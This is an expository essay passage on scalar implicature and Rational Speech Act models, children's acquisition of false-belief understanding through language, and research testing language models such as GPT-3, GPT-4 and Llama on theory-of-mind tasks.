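The calculation about the apples depended on Ben having only two things to say. Suppose he could also have said "some but not all", with no penalty for the extra words. A literal listener could identify the state from that phrase, just as they could from "all" in the other state. Ben would then be equally likely to say plain "some" in both states, and Ruth's probability for "not all" would fall from 3/4 to 1/2, whatever the value of α. The implicature comes back if the model penalises the longer phrase. With α at 1, a penalty that cuts the phrase's weight to a quarter gives a probability of 2/3. So a modeller can strengthen or remove an implicature by choosing what else the speaker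 could have said.

The prior matters as much. If all the apples in a bowl are red nine times out of ten, hearing "some" raises the listener's probability of "not all" only from 10% to about 19% when α is 1.

The strength of the implicature also varies between scales. "Warm" is to "hot" roughly as "some" is to "all", but as Cho (2026) notes in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, people rarely take "warm" to mean "not hot". Given the same prior and two words that are equally easy to produce, the basic formulas predict an equally strong implicature for both pairs, so something outside the formulas has to explain the difference.

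In the dentist example, Ben might have said "no", "nearly", "ask me tomorrow" or any number of other things, so it isn't clear where to begin listing the alternatives. Modellers usually write the list themselves or pay people to supply the missing knowledge. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) instead had language models propose the alternatives while ordinary code carried out the steps of the theory. The language models were good at proposing things a speaker might have said or meant, but they were less reliable at judging quantities defined by the theories than at making intuitive judgments. This method makes it possible to apply such theories to open-ended conversation, but a wrong prediction could come from either the theory or the language model.

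RSA can also include more rounds of reasoning. A more sophisticated speaker would choose words for a pragmatic listener instead of a literal one, and a more sophisticated listener would expect this. In the apple example with α at 1, another round raises Ruth's probability from 3/4 to 5/6. In reference games that need such extra rounds to single out an answer, participants have mostly performed at chance, although Goodman and Frank cite a study in which about 15% of people seemed to reason further. Simple examples can't show how many rounds a listener uses, because one who stops after the first round but expects a more careful speaker, with α at 2, also arrives at exactly 5/6.

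Goodman and Frank present RSA as a description of what a competent listener concludes, and leave open how the mind reaches those conclusions. Someone who had learned that "some" tends to mean "not all", except when the speaker hasn't checked, might give much the same answers as someone who worked through the three formulas. The model also describes groups better than individuals. In Goodman and Stuhlmüller's data, the median correlation between one participant's bets and the model's predictions was 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the averages. Fitting RSA well is a demanding test, because a listener's conclusions must depend on the speaker's knowledge in the right way, but passing it doesn't show that the listener, human or machine, represents a speaker at all.

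### Language models as listeners

RSA keeps literal meaning and pragmatic inference in separate components, as Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Contextual Inference Fails*. A language model learns both together from text, but researchers can still check whether its answers follow the same pattern as RSA's.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested how reasoning affects the interpretations of models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They gave each model a sentence such as "Some boys play", asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play (an inference called an implicature), and compared its answers with more and less reasoning. In 30 of 40 models with publicly available weights, reasoning made the interpretation of "some", "or" or both more literal. They also interrupted one model, Qwen3-8B, at various points and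 made it answer. It chose "not all" 36% of the time before any reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% at the end. Its reasoning had first drawn the implicature and then rejected it because "some" is compatible with "all". People, by contrast, tend to draw the implicature less often when they are rushed, though psychologists dispute how general this is.

The effect of reasoning can depend on how the question is asked. Reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more likely to choose "not all" when the choice was yes or no, but less likely when there were three options. Reasoning also strengthened the "not all" implicature in DeepSeek-V4, but Kou and colleagues tested that model only in the yes-or-no format.

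Kou and colleagues also adapted Goodman and Stuhlmüller's test, with scenarios in which the speaker had checked either everything or only part. In the scenarios they checked, a panel of annotators always judged "some" misleading when the speaker knew everything and fine when she didn't. Most of the language models hardly distinguished the two cases. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B chose "not all" only 4 percentage points more often for the fully informed speaker. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the exception, with a difference of 84 points at low reasoning effort and 62.5 at high effort. So at least one language model adjusts the implicature to the speaker's knowledge, as RSA predicts. The others could have learned that "some" suggests "not all" without learning when it doesn't. Kou and colleagues report results on this test only for models with public weights, and the strongest commercial models might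 do better.

High scores for recognising implicatures can mislead, because a model that nearly always takes "some" to mean "not all" can get a perfect score. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, tested whether models also detect when a speaker cancels an implicature. When Kou and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-8B without reasoning, it recognised every scalar implicature but only 46% of the cancellations. With full reasoning, it recognised 65% of the implicatures and 94% of the cancellations.

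*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found that many models are better at judging whether an utterance is appropriate than at producing an appropriate one. One might expect the two abilities to go together, because RSA builds its listener from a model of the speaker. But several of the models were also better at judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises than at drawing a valid one, so the gap may have little to do with pragmatics.

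Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Same Wavelength?*, found a related difference using a party game. The speaker sees a number on a scale between two opposites, for example 75 between "hot" (0) and "cold" (100), and gives a clue such as "early winter". The listener guesses the number. The best language models guessed nearly as accurately as people, and their average guesses correlated with people's at above 0.9. Adding an RSA calculation did not significantly improve accuracy. The models may already have been doing something similar, since their written reasoning often considered other clues the speaker could have given. Their guesses were also bunched too tightly around a few numbers, while people's varied, and Qiu and colleagues think this left little variation for the calculation to use.

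RSA did help the models give clues. Qwen3-32B proposed 32 candidates for each number and then favoured those from which it would have guessed the number correctly itself. Human listeners missed the number by an average of 15.5 points with the model's ordinary clues, 11.9 with its RSA clues, and 9.0 with clues written by people. But when Qwen3-32B was the listener, it missed by an average of 7.7 with its own RSA clues and 9.9 with the human ones. It had chosen clues that suited a listener like itself, which is a poor way to predict what people will understand.

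### Inferring minds from actions

Speaking is one kind of action, and the same method works for others. In Bayesian theory of mind, an observer assumes that people act more or less efficiently on their beliefs and desires, and works back from what they do:

P(mental state | actions) ∝ P(actions | mental state) × P(mental state)

Suppose a student walks past one food truck, looks round the corner at another, and comes back to the first. She probably wanted something else, believed it might be round the corner, and was disappointed. If she had wanted the first truck's food most, the detour would have been wasted effort, so that explanation gets a low probability. Researchers have built models that match people's judgments about scenes like this, but they have usually had to write out the possible beliefs, goals and actions by hand for each scene.

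In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) automated this step. Their system, LIRAS, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that can process images, to turn written instructions and pictures into a formal description of the scene and the person in it. A separate program then does the Bayesian inference. On the food-truck scenes, LIRAS's estimates of what the student believed correlated with people's at 0.80, compared with 0.52 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.01 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on its own. For what she wanted, the correlations were 0.75, 0.45 and 0.23.

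LIRAS didn't always have the advantage, as o3 did about as well on most of a set of puzzles about keys and doors. The scenes were also simple grids with the rules spelled out, and newer language models may have caught up. But Ying and colleagues also gave Gemini the formal description that LIRAS had produced and asked it to draw the conclusions itself. Its correlation with people's judgments about the student's beliefs was 0.03, so even with the scene laid out for it, Gemini could not infer what she was thinking from her actions.

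## Whether a theory of mind can be learned from language

A child can watch a woman walk past a food truck and turn back, and can also hear people talk about why she did it. A language model trained only on text has only the second kind of evidence. If children learn most of what they know about minds from talk, such a model might learn much the same things. But if language mainly helps children express what they have already learned by watching people, the model lacks most of the evidence they learned from.

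### Sentences about what people think

Children with better language skills tend to do better on false-belief tasks. Milligan, Astington and Dack (2007) combined 104 studies of children under seven and found that this link was stronger for some aspects of language than for others. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (de Villiers and de Villiers, 2025) reports that understanding of vocabulary accounted for 12% of the variation in false-belief scores in that analysis and syntax for 29%. Memory for a construction called a complement accounted for 44%, although fewer studies had measured it.

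A complement is a clause that gives what someone says or thinks, as in "Miriam's friend thought that Miriam baked the bread." That sentence can be true even if Miriam bought the bread, but "Miriam relaxed after she baked the bread" would then be false. Complements therefore let a speaker describe a false belief without saying anything false.

Young children struggle with complements, such as the clause "she found her slipper" in "The woman said she found her slipper." In one test, a researcher tells a child that a woman said she found her slipper, shows that it was really a mouse, and asks what the woman said she found. Three-year-olds answer "a mouse", although they only have to repeat what they have just heard. Jill de Villiers and Jennie Pyers followed 28 preschoolers for a year and found that the children began to pass false-belief tasks reliably once they understood complements.

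De Villiers and de Villiers later tested 258 preschoolers in Texas and Florida in September and again in the spring. They controlled for age, earlier false-belief scores and the ability to suppress an obvious response. In the spring, children's understanding of complements was more closely related to their false-belief scores than their vocabulary was, with standardised coefficients of 0.31 and 0.20. But when September language scores were used to predict spring false-belief scores, vocabulary was the stronger predictor, at 0.26 against 0.14 for complements. This study's evidence for a special role for complements therefore comes largely from measurements taken in the same few weeks, which are poor evidence of causation.

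Training experiments are better evidence. Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg (2003) took 60 preschoolers who had failed tests of both complements and false beliefs, and randomly assigned them to practise complements, false-belief stories or relative clauses. Practice with complements improved their scores on both kinds of test. Practice with false-belief stories improved only the false-belief scores, and practice with relative clauses didn't improve the false-belief scores.

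Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello (2003) trained 138 three-year-olds, some with misleading objects, such as a pen that looked like a flower. The children's false-belief scores improved when they practised complements without the objects, and improved most when the experimenter used complements to talk about what they had first thought an object was. Seeing the objects without any discussion of them did not improve scores. Language can evidently help a child who already has three years of experience with people, although that doesn't mean children normally learn this way.

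Not every child needs this particular grammar, either. Cantonese has almost no visible markers of complements, and its verbs can themselves indicate that a belief is false. In a large study in Hong Kong, children still did poorly on the complement test at six, and they did not seem to need to master complements before they could understand false beliefs.

### Growing up without a shared language

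Most deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign fluently, so they may miss years of conversation without having any general learning difficulty. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews how this affects their understanding of other people. In the study that began this research, Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal tested 26 deaf children with an average age of ten and a half. Only 35% passed both versions of the Sally-Anne task. The two children with deaf, signing parents did well, so Peterson and Siegal ran a second study that compared children by the language they had at home.

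| Children | Number | Average age | False-belief tasks passed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf, with a deaf signer at home | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Deaf, from hearing families, learned to sign later | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Moderate to severe hearing loss, using speech | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Hearing preschoolers | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

The late signers did much worse than hearing children half their age. They did not differ significantly from the other deaf groups in non-verbal intelligence or verbal ability, but the researchers used teachers' ratings to measure verbal ability, and these could easily miss a difference in grammar. Peterson and Siegal think the late signers lacked early conversations about things nobody can point to, such as thoughts.

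Conversation later in childhood seems to matter too. In a study of deaf children in Estonia and Sweden, those who had signed with their parents from birth did worse on theory of mind tests if their school taught only through speech and lipreading than if it also used sign language. Late exposure to sign language can't explain this difference, but families may have chosen the schools for reasons that also affected the results.

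A more extreme case comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children with no common language came together at a school in Managua in the late 1970s and early 1980s and began to create one. The first cohort's version had few ways of describing what people think, and younger children who arrived later developed it further. In *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested signers over two years with a version of the Sally-Anne story told in pictures. According to Scientific American, the signers chose between a picture of a boy looking for a toy under the bed, where it had been when he left, and one of him looking in the new place.

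Adults who had learned the early form of the language used few signs for mental states and failed the task, despite decades of dealing with people. Those whose language developed during the two years also got better at understanding false beliefs. This is strong evidence that social experience isn't enough to pass such tests, but it doesn't show what made the difference, because people who learned new signs for thinking also had new conversations about what others thought.

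In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) studied four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never learned a conventional language and communicated with their own gestures. These homesigners could tell what another person saw and passed the task with the outdated photograph, but they failed the false-belief task even though it required very little language. Six first-cohort signers and a group of hearing Spanish speakers with little schooling did better, but some of them also failed, so the task may have been hard for reasons other than language.

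In *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* (2023), the philosopher Endre Begby questions whether results like these amount to a deficit in theory of mind. The question is fair, since Bloom and German had already warned against concluding much from failure on this task. The homesigners also got on well with family, friends and strangers, so they must have understood a good deal about other people, regardless of how well they understood false beliefs.

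### Talk about minds at home

Hearing children differ in how much talk about mental states they are exposed to. Researchers measure this by counting how often parents use words such as "think", "want" and "upset" with their children. In *Family Correlates of False Belief Understanding in Early Childhood*, a meta-analysis of 93 studies, Rory Devine and Claire Hughes found that such talk had a correlation of 0.21 with false-belief scores measured at about the same time and 0.29 with later scores. Both correlations leave more than nine-tenths of the variation in children's scores unexplained, but the link with scores measured at about the same time remained when they took verbal ability into account.

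Devine and Hughes (2017), in *Let's talk*, tested the parents of 117 preschoolers as well as the children, because parents who are good at understanding minds might both talk about them more and pass the ability on genetically. Parents' own scores had little relation to how much they talked about mental states, and the talk, rather than the parents' scores, predicted the children's false-belief scores 13 months later.

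Part of the study in Texas and Florida was closer to an experiment, because researchers had randomly assigned the preschools to different curricula. Children whose teachers used a new curriculum with more books and activities scored 9.25 out of 14 on false-belief questions in the spring, compared with 7.63 for the others. The new curriculum also covered literacy and mathematics, so talk about minds may not explain the whole difference.

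### What infants expect

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds, who can barely talk, already expect people to act on false beliefs. If so, that expectation probably doesn't come from language. The infants watched an actor hide a toy in one of two boxes. In some versions, the toy then moved while she couldn't see it. In those versions, infants looked longer when she reached for the box that held the toy than when she reached for the box where she should have thought it was. Babies look longer at events they don't expect, as Baillargeon explains in the University of Illinois' *Bright Babies* (2005).

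Attempts to repeat such findings have often failed. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2018), in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, found no sign in 18-month-olds' looking times that they clearly predicted what someone with a false belief would do. Other experiments track whether children look towards where a person is about to go. Kulke and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate four influential tasks of this kind. They reliably replicated only one, and its effect disappeared when they removed confounds.

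With help from two of the original researchers, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) tried to repeat one of these results in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. They showed the original films to 160 two-year-olds and couldn't reproduce it. Only about half of the children looked to the right place even when they didn't need to consider a false belief, so the films were a poor test of what they understood about beliefs.

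Infants may instead keep track of what people know and don't know. To recognise that someone knows where a toy is, an infant doesn't have to imagine the toy anywhere other than where it is. This would fit Daniela O'Neill's finding that two-year-olds gave more help to a parent who hadn't seen where a toy went. *A theoretically driven meta-analysis of implicit theory of mind studies* also found that the replicable evidence came largely from tests of knowledge rather than false belief. But in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), the eye movements of 521 toddlers didn't distinguish a knowledgeable person from an ignorant one as predicted, although those of 703 adults did.

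Infants may still understand false beliefs, but the looking experiments are too unreliable to establish it. They are also a weak reason to dismiss the evidence from deaf adults. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, pointed out that nobody had given the Nicaraguan signers an eye-tracking test, so they might have looked at the right place while choosing the wrong picture.

### Concepts, formats and evidence

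It seems too strong to say that language supplies all concepts of mental states, so that a child who never encountered a word like "think" would have no idea that people think. Homesigners understand that another person sees something different, and children recognise that people want different things well before they can use complements. The claim is more plausible for false belief, because the homesigners failed false-belief tests and the evidence that infants understand false belief is poor.

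A more modest view is that language provides a format for representing beliefs. A child who can already sense that Sally doesn't know something may still struggle to keep "the chocolate is in the basket" in mind as Sally's view while knowing that it is false. The sentence "Sally thinks that the chocolate is in the basket" separates her view from the facts. The training experiments support this account, although the Cantonese results suggest that other constructions can also provide such a format.

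Language also supplies evidence about what people think, as when someone tells a child, "She looked there because she thought it was still in the basket." The findings on parents' talk and on schools for deaf children fit this explanation best. In practice, the evidence is hard to separate from the format, because a parent who uses a complement is usually also telling the child what someone thinks.

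A language model gets far more words, constructions and explanations than any child does. But the children in these studies had also spent years watching people look for things, and had wanted things themselves. Homesigners are nearly the opposite of a text-trained model, since they have a lifetime of social experience but no conventional language. Their failure on false-belief tasks suggests that passing may require language, but not that language is enough.

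### Whether text could be enough

Jacob Andreas gave an influential argument for what text can teach in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He suggested that a model trained to predict text can learn to infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote it, without having any of its own. With the conclusion about theory of mind added, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People write text, and what they write depends on what they believe, want and intend.
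2. Working out these mental states makes it easier to predict what comes next.
3. Training rewards better prediction, so a sufficiently capable model will come to represent the mental states.
4. A model that represents mental states and uses them to make predictions has at least part of a theory of mind.

One of Andreas's examples is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the text of Amazon reviews one character at a time. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable. The training data had no labels showing which reviewers liked their purchases, but this information was useful for predicting their words.

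Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. They imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows nothing about the islands taps the cable. It learns to predict the replies very well, then cuts the cable and takes one person's place. It manages small talk, but then the other person writes that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't work out a useful answer.

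They do not dispute premise 1. They define meaning as a relation between the forms of language and what people use them to communicate, and they object that the octopus receives only the forms. A bus timetable reveals little about its author's mind, but a large collection of text also contains many arguments, letters and novels, which reveal more. Fiction adds a complication, because whoever writes the Sally-Anne story knows where the chocolate is. A model that represented only the author's beliefs about its location would still get Sally's belief wrong, so it has to work out what the author wants Sally to believe.

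Premise 2 is true, but it may give a model little incentive to track beliefs. Suppose a model gives "basket" and "box" equal probabilities at a point in a story where Sally's belief determines which word is correct. Tracking her belief would reduce the model's prediction loss on that word by one bit. If such a word comes up once in every 10,000, the average reduction is only 0.0001 bits per word, so a small model might do better to use its capacity for spelling and grammar.

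Premise 3 is the most doubtful, since a model might learn simpler rules instead of tracking beliefs. The rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough for the usual Sally-Anne story. It fails if Anne phones Sally to say that she has moved the chocolate, and the model then needs another rule for phone calls, and another for calls that Sally doesn't believe. As with Ruth's exceptions for Ben, enough rules about what each person has seen and heard would amount to keeping track of beliefs. Argument alone can't determine how close a model gets to that point, but researchers have found signals of characters' beliefs inside models that had only been pretrained.

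The octopus argument matters most for premise 4. Today's language models readily give advice about bears, which counts against the prediction that a system trained only on text would have nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller can still maintain that the advice means something only to the person who reads it. But a system could learn that people who weren't told about a change act as if it hadn't happened, and apply this correctly to a change involving a coconut without knowing what a coconut is. So their objection is weaker against the claim that a text-trained model can infer beliefs than against the claim that it understands what those beliefs are about.

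Text doesn't label the writer's intentions, but children don't observe intentions directly either. They can see what a speaker is looking at, which helps them guess the speaker's intentions. Text offers only a partial substitute, such as when someone corrects a misunderstanding by saying, "No, I meant the other one."

### How much the statistics of text explain

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to estimate how much of people's success on the false-belief task could be explained by the statistics of language. They wrote twelve new stories, each in sixteen versions. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket either while he watches or while he is away. The story ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". They compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave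 to the two places with the words filled in by 613 people, each of whom completed one story.

GPT-3 favoured the right place 74.5% of the time, and people gave the right answer 82.7% of the time. Trott and colleagues then used GPT-3's probabilities to predict people's answers, and found that knowing whether the character had seen the object move still improved the predictions by a wide margin. The statistics that GPT-3 had learned could therefore account for some, but not all, of people's sensitivity to beliefs.

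The gap between GPT-3 and people is less certain than these figures suggest. Trott and colleagues excluded 513 of their 1,156 participants for wrong answers to questions about where the object had been. With everyone included, and counting only answers that named one of the two places, people scored 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. But this version of GPT-3 had received extra training in following instructions. The largest version without that training scored only 60.4%, which is a better guide to what the model had learned from predicting text alone.

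GPT-3 also favoured the original location after "Sean thinks" and the real one after "Sean goes to get", regardless of what Sean had seen. This suggests it had learned something about how people use "thinks", which writers often choose when a character is wrong. A reader who knew only that habit could answer many false-belief questions correctly.

Later models do much better on stories like these, but developers have usually trained them on people's preferences as well, so their scores are weaker evidence of what can be learned from text alone. Models also learn from far more language than children do. GPT-3's training text had more than 200 billion words, while a ten-year-old has heard perhaps 30 to 110 million. Even if a model trained on that much text matched people exactly, a child might not be able to learn the same things from a two-thousandth of the language.

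## Attributing false beliefs

GPT-3 did moderately well on stories like the one about Sean's book. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. A version of GPT-3 from May 2020 solved about 40% of them, and one from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds. GPT-3.5 solved 90% and GPT-4 95%. Because the later models did so much better, Kosinski suggested they might have acquired a theory of mind as a by-product of learning language.

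Half of the tasks were versions of the Sally-Anne story, and the rest were unexpected-contents tasks. In one of these, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, but she reads the label. The model then completes a sentence such as "She believes that the bag is full of". The correct answer is "chocolate", because the label is her only evidence of what the bag contains.

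A research assistant who didn't know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models' training text came from before September 2021. The models are very unlikely to have memorised these particular stories, but they could have learned a rule that works for all stories of this kind, such as that people believe labels.

### One bag of popcorn

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested for such rules by changing a few details of the story. In different versions, the bag is transparent, Sam cannot read, a friend she believes has told her what is inside, or she filled the bag and wrote the label herself. Sam has no good reason to expect chocolate in any of these versions, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 87% to 98%. When Ullman asked what Sam loves eating in the transparent-bag version, GPT-3.5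 favoured "popcorn", but an extra space in the story switched its answer to "chocolate".

Kosinski then rewrote the stories and added controls. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), each task has eight scenarios: the false-belief story, three versions in which the character's belief is true, and a copy of each with the two objects swapped. Each scenario has two prompts, one about what is in the bag and one about what Sam believes is in it. A model solves the task only if it answers all 16 prompts correctly.

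The table shows what happened to the popcorn bag in both studies. The last column gives a shortcut that would produce the wrong answer.

| Change to the story | Right answer | Model | Probability of "chocolate" | Shortcut that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chocolate | GPT-4 | 100% | Naming what is really in the bag |
| Popcorn and chocolate swapped | Popcorn | GPT-4 | 0% | Always preferring the same word |
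| Sam looks inside, then reads the label | Popcorn | GPT-4 | 11.5% | Repeating the label |
| The label is correct | Popcorn | GPT-4 | 0% | Assuming that Sam must be wrong |
| Sam reads the label, then a cousin tells her what is inside | Popcorn | GPT-4 | 0% | Ignoring what people tell her |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | GPT-3.5 | 95% | Repeating the label |
| Sam can't read | Not chocolate | GPT-3.5 | 98% | Assuming that anyone who sees a label understands it |
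| A friend tells Sam what is inside, then she reads the label | Popcorn | GPT-3.5 | 97% | Ignoring what people tell her |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Popcorn | GPT-3.5 | 87% | Ignoring what Sam did earlier |

GPT-4 looks much better than GPT-3.5 here, and probably was, but the two models were tested on different changes to the story. Ullman noticed that GPT-3.5 was especially likely to follow the label if Sam read it at the end of the story. In Ullman's version, the friend's warning comes before the label, while in Kosinski's, the cousin calls after Sam has read it. Only one of these GPT-4 controls had a misleading label come last, and that was the one where GPT-4 was least certain.

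The controls lowered GPT-4's score from 95% to 75%. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski rewrote the stories, and to 20% when he added the true-belief versions. Someone guessing between two words would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts, so GPT-4's 75% can't be luck. But a task counts as solved only if the model gets every prompt right. A model that got each prompt right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve only about 19% of the tasks, so GPT-3.5's 20% doesn't mean that it got most prompts wrong. Kosinski put GPT-4 level with six-year-olds, but studies of children typically score them less strictly.

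Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a good average. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with 99% of multiplication, because it evidently hasn't learned how to multiply. Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a handful of failures says little about how often a model fails. Ullman has the better argument if the claim is that a model has learned a general way to work out beliefs. But the failures count against that claim only if the beliefs are what the model gets wrong, and Kosinski pointed out that GPT-3.5 might just not understand transparency. The dispute continued after *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published Kosinski's final version (2024). The following July the journal carried a reply from Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025),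 titled *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*

### Why transparent containers cause trouble

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) expanded Ullman's examples into a dataset with up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's stories. It also showed how similar the original stories were. One has a bottle of beer labelled "wine" and another has a company hard drive of audio files labelled "video files", but their sentences match almost one for one. A model that has learned the template can therefore solve a story with new objects and characters by filling them in.

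GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8% of the transparent-container questions right. That is worse than a coin toss, so something was biasing the models towards the container's label rather than merely confusing them.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find where the models' reasoning went wrong by spelling out one step at a time in the story. They used 14 of these stories and asked each model about every version 20 times. GPT-4 was right 20% of the time when the story called the container transparent, and no more often when it added that anyone could see inside. Its accuracy rose to 40% when the story said that the character looked at the container, and to 90% when it said that she looked and "recognizes what is inside".

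The extra sentence did not help simply by putting more words between the label and the answer, since GPT-4 scored 27% when the character recognised what the label said instead of the contents. Mentioning her mind was not enough either, since GPT-4 scored 56% when she "visualizes" the contents. Pi and colleagues conclude that the model failed to infer that someone who looks into a transparent container recognises what is in it. They treat this as a gap in common sense rather than in reasoning about beliefs. That seems a little generous, because working out what someone knows from what she can see is a basic part of theory of mind, and the sentence saying that she recognises the contents gives the model that inference. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% even with this help.

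Ullman assumed that anyone with a theory of mind would get the altered stories right. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested this assumption by giving altered Sally-Anne stories to 757 people. In one, Lucy puts a carton of orange juice in a cupboard and goes to school, and Mia moves it to the fridge. According to the study's supplement, people also tended to say, wrongly, that Lucy would look where she had left the juice when both containers were transparent. They made the same mistake when Mia had moved the carton from the top of the cupboard, where Lucy had left it, to the top of the fridge and Lucy had looked around the room.

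So the transparent containers are poor evidence that models lack something people have, because people may also follow the familiar script or assume that Lucy goes to the cupboard out of habit. The phone call is much better evidence. When Mia told Lucy that she was going to move the juice, and Lucy believed her, people gave the right answer, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed. Going by where Lucy last saw the juice gives the wrong answer here, and understanding why doesn't require knowing anything about glass or plastic.

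### Five tests and 1,907 people

Besides the altered stories, Strachan and colleagues' main comparison of models and people used five tests: false beliefs, hints, irony, faux pas, and Strange Stories, in which readers explain why a character said something, such as a lie or a double bluff. They ran each test 15 times on each of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 70B, and gave it to about 50 people. Including the follow-up experiments, 1,907 people took part.

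Strachan and colleagues found that people and all three models they tested got nearly everything right on the standard false-belief stories. GPT-4 also did at least as well as people on hints, irony and Strange Stories. To check for contamination (whether a model had seen the test in its training data), the researchers wrote new items with the same logic but different content. GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the published ones, so it evidently hadn't just memorised the answers. It may still have learned a template, since the new items kept the same logic.

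The faux pas test was the exception. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible, and hopes Jill will replace them. The test question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 often replied that the story didn't include this information. GPT-3.5 did even worse, while Llama 2, generally the weakest of the three models, scored higher than the human participants.

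Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, and GPT-4 now got every item right. It could work out what Lisa probably believed, but wouldn't commit to an answer that the story left open, which is hard to call a mistake. They suspect that OpenAI's training against making things up caused this caution, though they couldn't test that.

Llama 2's perfect score was less impressive than it looked, because the right answer to the original question is always no. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker's remark suggested that she didn't know, that she did, or neither. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction each time, as people's did, and its answer was "unsure" in 42 of 90 neutral cases. Llama 2's answers to the neutral stories were similar to its answers when the speaker seemed to know. Its perfect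 score probably came from a habit of assuming ignorance, so GPT-4 showed more understanding on this test despite its lower score.

### Stories built to defeat a model

Researchers who write altered stories by hand have to guess which ones a model will get wrong. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents ExploreToM, a program that searches for such stories. The program builds a story from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an apple or telling someone where it is. After each action it updates a record of what every character knows, so it can generate questions and answers without relying on a language model. It tests the model on various continuations and keeps extending the stories on which the model does worst.

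Some stories also include a secret witness, or someone who misses an event because they are looking at their phone. In earlier generated datasets, two people who saw the same event always knew that the other had seen it.

On questions about what one character thinks or knows, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored as low as 9% on these stories and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as low as 0%. Among the 18 kinds of story, GPT-4o did worst on those in which people moved objects between containers and rooms, and Llama on those in which people moved objects between containers with secret witnesses or distracted people present. On stories built around private conversations, GPT-4o reached 77% and Llama 75%. Because the program looks for stories that the model gets wrong, these scores don't estimate how often it would fail on an ordinary story. They do show that both models can fail even when the question doesn't involve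 nested beliefs.

The models may have failed because they lost track of where the objects were. Sclar and colleagues found them unreliable even on plain questions about where things were, and a model can't work out that Anne missed the apple's last move if it doesn't know where the apple went. But object tracking doesn't seem to be the whole problem. When Sclar and colleagues trained models on generated stories, it was crucial to include some that required reasoning about what people knew, not just where things were.

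That training raised the score of the small model Llama 3.1 8B by 27 percentage points on ToMi, an older set of generated Sally-Anne stories. A high score on a public test could therefore mean that a model reasons well about beliefs or that its developers trained it on similar stories. Ullman declined to publish a generator of altered stories for this reason, and apologised in a footnote for probably having spoiled the altered stories for future researchers anyway. Shapira and colleagues also noticed that models tended to do best on the oldest tests. This might be because the models had seen those tests in training, but older tests may also be easier, since researchers write harder ones as models improve.

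### Higher-order beliefs

ToMi also includes questions about what one person thinks another thinks. In one story, Jackson leaves the hall and Chloe moves a pair of boots from the bathtub to the pantry. The question is where Chloe thinks Jackson will look for the boots, and the answer is the bathtub. Jackson will actually look there, so a model can answer correctly by working out what Jackson believes and ignoring Chloe. Arslan and colleagues' story about Murat and Ayla avoided this problem, and stories with secret witnesses in ExploreToM can avoid it too.

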